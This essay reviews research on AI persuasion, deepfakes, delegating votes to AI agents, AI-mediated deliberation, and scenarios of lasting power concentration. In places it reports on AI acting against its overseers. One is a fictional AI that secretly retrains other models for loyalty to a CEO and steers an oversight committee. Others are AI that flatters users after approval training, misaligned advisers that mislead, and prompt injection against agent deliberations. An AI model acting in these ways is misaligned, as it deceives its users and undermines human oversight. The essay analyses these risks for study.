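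AI equalises the quality of campaigns much more than their reach. A poor campaign's chatbot may argue as well as a rich one's, but the rich campaign can still buy more texts and advertisements to start conversations. The California campaign overcame this disadvantage partly by knocking on doors, which takes many willing people. Small groups are therefore likely to gain most when they already have members or volunteers, or when nobody else was making their case. Chong and Druckman's results are encouraging for small groups, because a strong argument heard once can compete with weaker ones heard repeatedly.

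A survey after each election could show whether AI is widening the debate or just making it more expensive. It would ask voters which campaigns' chatbots they had talked to. Cheap advocacy would be doing some good if a growing share of voters had heard from both sides and small campaigns accounted for more of the conversations. The race between campaigns would be harming deliberation if they spent more each cycle, fewer people replied, and most of those who did heard from only one side.

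## What if citizens withdraw from public argument or delegate it to AI?

Rival campaigns and slanted assistants do damage by changing what people think, but public argument could also fail without anyone changing their mind. People who can't tell which strangers are human, or which recordings are real, might stop listening and speaking up. Others might still care about the results but leave the arguing, and eventually the voting, to AI agents. Neither scenario depends on persuasion, so the limits on AI persuasion in everyday life would not prevent either one.

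### Trust and votes

In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at the University of Oxford, accepts that chatbots can change minds but doubts that they will swing elections soon. Simon argues that people hold firm views, have limited attention and are sceptical of political messages. Simon worries more about the everyday use of AI by governments, parties, platforms and newsrooms, even when they mean well. In many countries the public already dislikes these uses and expects AI to make the institutions worse. Voters who believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections may lose faith in the results, even if little meddling takes place.

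The field evidence supports the first half of Simon's argument well. The second half has less support, because people who tell a pollster that AI will make the news worse may still go on reading it. The two halves are also in tension. People's scepticism of political messages is one reason to expect little persuasion, but Simon fears the same scepticism extending to honest reporters and electoral commissions.

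Scepticism helps only if people can direct it at the right content. Suppose that 5 of every 100 political videos someone sees are fake. A person who believes all of them is wrong 5 times. A person who rejects 40 at random still believes 3 fakes and also rejects 38 real videos, which makes 41 mistakes. Random suspicion reduces mistakes only when more than half of the videos are fake. Believing a fake could do more harm than rejecting a real video, but it would have to do far more harm to make up the difference.

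### Doubting what is real

Warnings about fakes can produce this indiscriminate suspicion. In two online survey experiments, telling voters about deepfakes, which are convincing recordings of events that never happened, made them more likely to disbelieve both real and manipulated videos but no better at telling them apart. Before the 2026 midterms, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts worried AI-made campaign advertisements might also lead voters to doubt genuine footage.

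*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted AI-written material less when it appeared alongside human writing and they couldn't be sure which was which. Most political forums of the 2030s will probably mix the two in this way. The same review cites 13 experiments in which people trusted work less once its maker disclosed using AI. A campaign that labels its AI-written posts would therefore lose trust that a dishonest rival would keep until somebody caught it.

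People often reject a fake for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a recording, shared on X in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated, but only about 10% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their politics, and some people believed the recording but reinterpreted it to suit their side. They would probably have treated a real recording in much the same way.

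### Blaming AI

Politicians can exploit this uncertainty by calling real evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of something flying out of an upstairs White House window. Trump replied that it was probably AI, although his press team had indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado.

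Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. When the report was in writing, the false claim won the politician more support than either silence or an apology, but it mostly failed when the report was on video. The claims often raised support without clearly making people doubt the scandal, so some supporters may only have wanted an excuse to stay loyal.

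The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested video again in early 2024, showing 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. The politician then either apologised or claimed that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politician scored about 4.2 after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology.

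The lie's large advantage over an apology overstates how much lying helps, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Nobody in the experiment saw a politician who said nothing. Schiff and colleagues did compare lying about a video with saying nothing, and found little benefit, so both results could be right. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the lie's advantage came from people doubting the video. The rest may have arisen because confessing hurt the politicians who apologized.

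Still, on average, people who read the apology leaned slightly towards thinking the clip was real, while those who read the false denial leaned slightly towards thinking it was fake. If that effect grows as fakes improve, voters could lose the kind of evidence that politicians have found hardest to explain away.

### An older decline

AI did not start the dismissal of evidence as fake or the spread of made-up news. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* describes how Trump apologised for the *Access Hollywood* tape within hours of its release in 2016 but reportedly suggested a year later that it wasn't authentic. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as fake photos. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 survey, taken before ChatGPT existed, in which 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least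 sometimes, a share that could not rise much further.

Neither team found that false claims of fakery lowered people's general trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues found that people who took the real clip for a fake trusted the media less, but that may be because people who already distrust the media are quicker to suspect a fake. A single session also can't show whether years of such claims lower trust.

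On this evidence, people have mostly used AI to justify distrust they already had. Researchers could test whether AI adds to this distrust by repeating the 2020–2022 experiments every year with new videos. If denials start to work as well against video as against text, while general trust falls no faster than before, AI is the most likely cause.

### How a forum empties

People who doubt what they see may still take part in politics, so distrust alone doesn't produce withdrawal. Once people start to leave a forum, though, those who suspect that other accounts are fake are more likely to be right. In a forum with 900 people and 100 bots, one account in ten is fake. If half of the people leave, the share of fakes rises to 18% without anyone adding a bot. The remaining members then have more reason to go, and an operator who wants to fake a majority needs fewer accounts to do it. Either an AI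 swarm or a rumour of one could start this process.

For withdrawal to damage collective decisions, several things must be true:

- People actually stop taking part, and don't just complain about bots while they carry on posting.
- They leave because they doubt who is human or what is true. Plenty of people already avoid political argument because it is unpleasant.
- They don't move the discussion somewhere they trust more, such as a public meeting or a forum that checks identities.
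- Officials and journalists still treat the emptied forum as a guide to what the public thinks, or have nothing to replace it.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. People who distrust strangers online could just as well return to meetings, local groups and established news outlets. That might improve discussion for those with time to attend, but it would shut out many others.

An early sign that AI is driving citizens away from public argument would be a drop in participation by long-standing members of open political forums, with no similar drop in forums where members know that everyone is human. A decline in trust as measured by national surveys would be an unreliable sign, because trust was already low or falling in many countries before AI could have had much effect.

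### Handing politics to an agent

The first reason to delegate is that most people don't have time to follow a pension reform, a planning dispute and a school board race. A personal AI agent could read the documents, choose news by its owner's interests instead of a platform's, and help the owner work out what they want. It could also watch for manipulation, such as by warning its owner that a companion chatbot has begun to steer them. A more ambitious agent could act as an advocate, contesting an unfair decision by a public agency or joining thousands of other agents to bargain with a company that no customer could take on alone.

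These ideas have appeal, especially for people who have never had a lawyer or a lobbyist. People already delegate most political decisions to legislators and officials. European foresight experts imagined an AI-facilitated direct democracy in which delegation went wrong mainly because citizens stopped checking. Delegation also has problems that careful checking would not solve.

One danger is that the companies that run today's large platforms are likely to supply most of the AI agents. An agent that handles all of someone's dealings gives its supplier more influence over that person than any social network has. Having many competing suppliers and an easy way to switch between them would reduce the danger.

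Taking part in public argument also benefits the participants. AI agents could have spoken for the poor patients who were missing from Oregon's meetings, which would have been better than silence. But the other residents would still not have met those patients or had to justify the cuts to them face to face, and people who argue in person sometimes come to see a decision from the other side.

People on the losing side of a decision also need to understand how they lost. Anyone can follow a ballot count, but almost nobody can follow how a million agents turned their owners' habits into a compromise, even if the developer publishes every detail of the model. It is therefore safer for agents to inform and organise people than to make the decision for them.

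### How well can a model vote for someone?

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies "digital twins", AI models that stand in for individual citizens. One test used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained models on half of the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

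The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a simple rule that assumes every voter prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, so their predictions relied on more than party loyalty.

An accuracy of 76.7% is poor for an agent that votes on someone's behalf. If the errors were independent, the agent would get ten votes in a row right only about 7% of the time. But the models in the test are now old, and they had no information about a person's earlier choices, so they were predicting what people of a certain type would want. An agent with access to years of someone's conversations should do considerably better.

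Even very accurate agents could produce the wrong overall result if they predicted some people's votes more accurately than others'. In Brazil, the models predicted the choices of liberals and university graduates more accurately than those of other volunteers. Suppose that 48% of voters support a measure, and agents vote correctly for 90% of supporters but only 80% of opponents. The measure gets 43.2% from supporters and 10.4% from opponents whose agents voted incorrectly, so it passes with 53.6% although most voters oppose it. If the agents were right 85% of the time for both groups, it would fail.

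The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group thought. A random sample of about 13 volunteers accounted for roughly 30% of the differences in popularity among the policies, and adding the best model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. Governments may be tempted to use such predictions because they cost less than consulting the public.

A participant could also tamper with the discussion among agents through prompt injection, which means wording a comment so that an AI system treats part of it as an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero uses material from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to test such attacks, which aim to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the apparent consensus.

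Deliberation lets people reconsider their choices after hearing the other side. Even a perfect prediction would give officials only the choice a person would make today, before hearing it. The residents of Oregon might have predicted their own first reactions quite accurately, but the list improved because people went back and argued about it.

### Out of practice

People who let AI do their political thinking may get worse at it. *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (Giovanola, 2026) describes how this could happen. People tend to trust automated answers too much, and those who rely heavily on a chatbot put less effort into questioning how it frames an issue. Over time they may lose confidence in their own judgement and depend on systems whose criteria they don't understand. They would then be easier to persuade, which would link this scenario to the others.

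Giovanola cites research for several of these steps but gives no measurement of how much anyone's political reasoning has declined. The UK government's experiment, in which people learned about as much from a chatbot as from an ordinary search, is mildly reassuring. But it measured knowledge after a short task, so it is weak evidence about someone who has gone five years without comparing two candidates unaided.

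The effect of delegation also depends on what the AI replaces. A voter who used to read three newspapers and now reads one summary may lose some skill at judging political arguments, while one who used to pick a school board candidate by surname probably has no such skill to lose. A good test would give some people a political assistant for a year, then take it away and ask them and a comparison group to judge an unfamiliar ballot measure from the original documents. If the former users missed more of the weak arguments than the comparison group did, that would be evidence that relying on the assistant had weakened their judgment.

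### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began to argue in public about how much people should delegate to AI. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments. Ball said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball despises the view and thinks it overestimates how fast AI will displace people, since unemployment has stayed lower than its believers would have predicted. But Ball conceded that many basic principles of liberalism may not survive if companies run by AI begin to outcompete human ones. Ball published the lecture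 on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, marked as a personal view.

A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

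Other executives had already taken the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to democratic processes and that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He called handing government to AI a terrible idea, but took a mixed view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control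 without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Altman, Wang and Amodei all publicly oppose handing society over to AI. They disagree more about who is sincere. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but a voting agent can do both. Filling in one person's ballot looks like a task, but if agents fill in most of a city's ballots, they are choosing its government, even though each owner has only automated a chore. A society could hand itself over this way without any company or legislature deciding to do so. In *Gradual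 Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect much the same when AI gradually replaces human participation.

### What delegation assumes

The actors in this scenario are busy citizens and the companies that supply their agents, and the channel is any procedure that accepts an agent's word for its owner's. It can do serious damage only under these conditions:

- Public bodies let agents comment, negotiate or vote for people. Consultations are the easiest place to start, because many officials have no way to tell who wrote a comment.
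- Many people delegate the choice itself as well as the reading. Few seem to do so yet, since Claude's users, for example, rarely ask it how to vote.
- The agents' choices differ, in a consistent direction, from those their owners would make after hearing the arguments.
- Owners don't notice, or don't care enough to change the settings.

The second condition could change quickly if people routinely use agents to shop, book travel and deal with the tax office, since politics would then be one more task to hand over. The third is the least certain, because nobody has compared modern agents with owners who have had time to deliberate.

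A public body could look for early signs that citizens are delegating argument to AI well before anyone automates a ballot. It could ask a random sample of people whose agents had commented on a proposal what position the agent took and why. If most can answer, the agents are helping them to speak. If agents submit more comments while fewer owners know what their agents argued for, people have begun to leave the argument to AI.

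## Could AI persuasion bring a lasting loss of self-government?

A city that regrets letting AI agents fill in residents' ballots can change the rule if somebody notices the problem and enough voters want to fix it. Some writers on the long-term future worry that AI persuasion could remove both safeguards. A society that reasons badly is slower to notice its mistakes, including those about AI. And a ruler who won power by shaping what people believe can use the same tools to stop them from wanting that power back.

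Five accounts, written between 2020 and 2025, describe how people might permanently lose control of their governments. They rely, to very different degrees, on four conditions:

- **Stronger persuasion:** AI becomes far more persuasive than any system tested so far.
- **Control by one actor:** a single person, company or government decides what the leading systems do.
- **No effective rival:** nobody else has the tools, money or leverage to push back.
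- **No way back:** the people who lost power can't regain it later.

### Trusted companions and stronger ideologies

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Risks from AI persuasion* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Barnes accepted that most persuasion is weak. Natural selection would have worked against people who did whatever a stranger told them, so a short conversation shouldn't easily change how anyone acts on something important. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but their time is limited in a way that an AI companion's or assistant's is not.

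In the next steps of this argument, companies train AI on users' approval, which is easy to measure, and the systems learn to say what people like to hear. Many users come to trust their AI more than their friends. Political and religious movements then use AI to keep their members and teach their children, while parents keep those children away from any AI that might convert them. Society ends up either split into groups that can't cooperate or under a stable authoritarian government.

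The risk of a lasting loss of self-government depends mostly on AI persuasion becoming stronger, and Barnes defined stronger persuasion clearly enough to test. In the demanding version of the definition, people know that the AI may lie and show them fake videos, but after talking to it for as long as they like, about half trust it above their other sources for the next few days. In the milder version, about half of users form a bond with an AI over some months, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.

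Nobody has run either test. The demanding version seems unlikely, because the effect of even the best measured conversations mostly disappears within a year. The milder version is an open question, because the month-long companion study measured attachment, not political opinions.

Barnes estimated the danger from AI persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals. It would matter most if persuasive AI arrived at least a year before AI that can plan and act over months, since a system with that ability would have many other ways to gain power. That order now looks less likely, because AI agents have improved quickly at long tasks while their measured persuasiveness has barely changed since late 2025.

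Kokotajlo's argument in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) depends on much less powerful technology. He expected slow progress, improving defences and only a modest decline in how well societies reason. But he thought even a modest decline could make people too slow to deal with the risks of AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would be a more important problem than AI alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

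In Kokotajlo's account, movements use AI to recruit outsiders and to strengthen their own members' faith. Many members would willingly use it on themselves. Bigger movements have more money and data, so they build better tools and grow further, until a few dogmatic ideologies dominate. He later accepted a reader's suggestion that the number of ideologies might not fall, but that each might become harder to leave.

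This argument depends most on the absence of an effective rival. Suppose two movements start out equal, and better tools let one of them grow 10% faster than the other in each round of recruitment. After 10 rounds it has 72% of their combined members, and after 24 rounds it has 91%. If the other movement copies the tools after five rounds, the leader's share stays at 62%.

So far, rivals have been able to copy persuasive skill quite easily, even with small downloadable models. Access to an audience is much harder to copy, so a lasting lead would more likely come from owning the assistant or feed that everyone uses than from having better arguments.

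Kokotajlo mentions suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements. These examples are inconclusive, because printing also left Europe with more rival churches than before, the opposite of a few ideologies taking over.

### A chief executive behind the throne

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a story set mainly in 2027 and 2028. The head of OpenBrain, a fictional company with the world's best AI, fears that the government is about to push him aside.

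1. He gives an unmonitored AI model access to the company's systems, and it retrains OpenBrain's other models so that they secretly serve him.
2. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. The government sets up an oversight committee, but the AI talks ambitious members out of seizing more power for themselves.
3. The AI and the committee lobby the government to put all American computing power for AI into one project. This sidelines OpenBrain's domestic rivals.
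4. The AI writes speeches for anyone who asks, but does it best for the chief executive and his allies. It also tilts social media in his favour.
5. An ally wins the presidency and appoints him as an adviser. He replaces the other advisers with loyalists, and the president becomes a figurehead.

Control by one actor matters most, because the chief executive has practically won after the first step, before the AI has persuaded the public of anything. Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want but can't reliably check what its goals are, and admits that the two assumptions are in tension. A chief executive in this position couldn't be sure that the AI was loyal to him either, because an AI that was using him would look the same from the outside.

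Members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the story, have guessed the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. The group also thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent such a dictatorship, and more easily than it could prevent AI from developing bad goals.

In the comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader doubted that subtle nudges could multiply the CEO's odds of success by more than ten. A tenfold increase would raise a one-in-1,000 chance to only about 1%, while an even chance would require odds about a thousand times better. The reader also doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power without the losing side noticing something was wrong.

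Kastner replied that the AI might need no more political skill than the best humans have, if it also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The chief executive also starts out rich and famous. The reader agreed that a vastly superhuman AI would probably succeed, so the two mostly disagreed about what an AI that was only an excellent politician could do with millions of copies of itself.

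Another reader pointed out that there is research on nudging large groups, but none showing that AI can get particular individuals to do particular things. The second and third steps depend on AI being able to do this. Experiments on AI persuasion measure average effects across thousands of strangers, most of whom had nothing at stake.

### Elections that stop mattering

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three forces that could reinforce one another and concentrate power, with or without a planned takeover. Some people may use AI to seize power. Others may become so rich that institutions can't constrain them. And most people may lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together. Hadshar calls this third force "epistemic interference", which includes secrecy, biased AI advisers and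 campaigns aimed at individual legislators. She says it probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how the United States could keep holding elections while voters lost real power. In this scenario, AI does nearly all the paid work, so people depend on the state for their income. Political parties choose candidates with the help of AI that is biased towards the companies supplying it. The candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people think about questions such as whether AI should have rights.

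The most important step is that workers and officials lose their leverage, which leaves the oligarchs with no effective rival at home. Today workers can strike and officials can refuse an order, but people whose labour nobody needs have much less to withhold. Persuasion doesn't cause this weakness, though it helps to keep people from noticing it or organising.

Qureshi asked why people wouldn't simply distrust what AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar conceded that very bad AI advice might do less harm than slightly bad advice, because people would stop using it. She worries more about journalists and judges, who may need AI to keep up with events. But in *New 80k problem profile*, she wrote that she found surprisingly little analysis of how epistemic interference would happen.

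Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose self-government even without oligarchs. In their account, governments and markets have served people partly because both needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Pay for human labour has stayed at around 60% of America's national income for over a century. If AI did that work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies, much as some states live on oil, and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't.

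The obvious remedies could make things worse. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, for example, citizens come to depend on the government more than it depends on them. Culture could also drift toward harmful ideologies. In the past, a movement that ruined its followers eventually lost them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideology whatever happened to its believers.

This account relies most on the loss being permanent, since it has no leader to overthrow and doesn't require a leap in persuasion. The comparison with oil states gives it some support, but oil states don't all turn out the same. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and in this scenario most people would do neither.

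### Does any of this need strong persuasion?

| Account | What carries the most weight | What persuasion does |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes | Much stronger persuasion | Drives the whole process |
| Kokotajlo | A lead that rivals can't copy | Drives the process through small gains |
| Kastner | One person's secret control of AI | Wins over officials, then the public |
| Hadshar | Citizens' loss of leverage | Keeps people from noticing or organising |
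| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Makes resistance harder |

Only Barnes's argument would fail if AI never became much more persuasive than it is now. Kastner's story would have to change, and an earlier draft had a military coup instead of the gradual rise. Tom Davidson, who researches such coups, argues in episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025) that they could be as serious a danger as AI with the wrong goals.

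AI might make persuasion less important to a would-be dictator. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and anyone who attempts one has to persuade many soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stay out of the way. According to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Automated weapons that obeyed one person would remove the need to persuade those forces.

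Where persuasion does matter, the audience may be very small. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who already tend to expect AI to turn out well. Closely divided committees are also vulnerable, because changing one vote can reverse a decision. Suppose a nine-member board is about to reject a proposal by five votes to four, and an AI adviser has an independent 20% chance of winning over each opponent. It would win over at least one about 67% of the time, or about 23% of the time if the chance for each opponent were only 5%.

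Those percentages are invented, and real board members also hear from colleagues, staff and opposing lobbyists. But the calculation shows why a modest advantage could matter more in a committee than in a national election.

### How lasting is lasting?

Calling a loss of self-government irreversible is a strong claim. If a country has the same chance *r* of recovering its democracy each year, the chance that it still hasn't recovered after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

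| Chance of recovery each year | Still not recovered after 20 years | Still not recovered after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

Twenty years without self-government, as in the first row of the table, would be a disaster for the people living through them, but writers on the long-term future worry about the last row. A regime would have to remove nearly every cause of recovery at the same time to bring about that outcome.

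Hadshar explains how AI might make a loss of self-government last. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and rival powers outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a regime that ruled the whole world would have no rivals. Strikes would achieve nothing if machines did the work, and automated forces could put down an uprising. An AI government could also go on applying a dictator's values after the dictator died. If several powers survived, they might have AI systems enforce a permanent division of the world between them, although nobody knows whether that is technically possible.

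Persuasion deals with only one of these causes, opposition at home. A government that had convinced all its citizens would still face foreign competitors and the death of its leader. The argument that the loss would be permanent therefore depends mainly on force, automation and global reach, about which the persuasion experiments provide almost no evidence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes things worse, and nobody organises effectively against the trend. Technologies have usually provoked conflict, and people have sometimes declined to use them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people may see the problem and still fail to coordinate because AI companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments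 and public opinion.

The objection makes a steady loss of power less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can start the run that ruins a bank. The same could happen to elections. If enough people stayed at home because they believed voting no longer mattered, a small group could manage the remaining voters more easily.

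### Limits that intelligence doesn't remove

One objection to all the accounts that give persuasion a large role is that some things can't be done with words, however clever the speaker. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Levels of superpersuasion*, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable prediction, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. AI's success at raising money for charity is only weak evidence against their prediction, because donors gave at most £1 and many were probably glad to. A harder test would be to have AI try to persuade people to do something they would regret.

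Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. The most obvious limit on persuasion is people's attention. A more intelligent AI can make better use of ten minutes with a voter, but it can't make the voter give it more time. People also have evidence from their own lives, such as what their rent costs. And the other side can respond unless somebody has silenced it, which takes a kind of power other than persuasion.

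These limits apply best to a stranger making a pitch. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI will be more like an adviser than a salesman. People will rely on it because its advice is usually good and ignoring that advice would lose them money or time, so they may not notice the occasional piece of advice that serves somebody else.

This is the best answer to Caplan, since a trusted adviser doesn't need magic words. But an adviser can safely mislead people only about things they can't check. Unlike a patient, who often finds out whether a treatment worked, a voter may never learn whether a trade policy did, so politics is one of the subjects on which a generally reliable AI could mislead people for longest. A rival adviser could still expose it, so the risk of permanent harm again depends on whether rivals survive.

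General distrust of AI would be a poor substitute for a rival adviser, because people could reject sound arguments along with unsound ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises this possibility. For example, a legislature used to ignoring AI-written analysis might dismiss a correct warning that its pension system was about to fail.

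## Under what conditions would deliberation hold up or improve?

Every damaging scenario depends on steps that can fail, and deliberation could hold up in the 2030s simply because enough of those steps fail. It could also improve if public bodies use AI to help citizens talk to one another.

In the first of these scenarios, politics carries on much as it does now. The actors are voters, platforms, pollsters and officials, and the channels are the feeds, surveys, consultations and assistants that people already use. It assumes that:

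- most people still decline to have long political conversations with AI
- competing assistants make different mistakes, and some users compare them
- officials check who is behind comments and polls before they rely on them.

An early sign that deliberation is holding up would be that agencies receive more comments each year, while the share of named senders who confirm that they wrote theirs stays high.

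In the more hopeful scenario, public bodies consult far more people than an assembly can seat, and AI does work that used to need trained staff. The actors are those bodies and their technology suppliers, and the channel is an organised forum. Here the assumptions are that:

- AI improves the discussion and doesn't just speed it up
- the people who join resemble the people affected
- nobody tilts the system that summarises their views
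- officials change a decision as a result.

An early sign that deliberation is holding up would be that governments publish what they did with each recommendation, and that the share they adopt stays steady as more people take part.

### How an AI mediator finds common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 participants. Small groups took up questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

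1. Each person writes a short statement of their opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
5. The members criticise the winner, the system writes revised drafts, and the group votes again.

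Suppose two members of a group of five prefer draft A, then B, then C. Two others prefer C, then B, then A, and the fifth prefers B, then A, then C. B wins because it beats both A and C by three to two, although only one person likes it best. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular.

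About 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). This lead is modest, but the groups also ended up less divided than they began, and the results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. No public body was waiting to use the results, so no decision followed. The participants also never spoke to one another and saw only the mediator's account of what the group thought, which is a limited way to exchange reasons.

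### Trials with people, and with their agents

A chatbot can also prepare people for a group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

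Discussions among people who had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those in the video condition, so the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit was mainly in groups whose members disagreed.

However, the same AI model coached the participants and did the scoring, so they may have picked up habits that it rewards. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's and against human ratings of 108 messages, which makes this less of a worry. They also found that people who used the chatbot changed their opinions during the private session, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. A slanted chatbot could therefore sway people before anyone else had a chance to object.

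Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform has been tried on a much larger scale, with more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Its software runs the speaking queue, moves the agenda along and privately nudges quiet members. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, and a trial in Nepal had mostly similar results.

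Similar shifts don't prove that people understood each other equally well. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, say they have not managed to reproduce the coffee breaks and shared meals where participants get to know one another.

These tools save organisers more effort than they save participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back, so their attention limits the scale. One response is to let people send an AI agent in their place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026) had 746 people try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most people liked joining in best, even though the other participants were all AI agents.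 Sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and joining in.

In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when instructed to write at greater length or cooperate less. A consultation full of agents might therefore give more influence to people who tell their agents to be pushy.

### Did any decision follow?

Governments already use AI in public consultations, mostly to analyse comments, answer questions and translate. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a study of 50 cases in 22 countries. The results of such consultations are hard to trace, as with Engaged California, a state programme that has run three rounds since February 2025.

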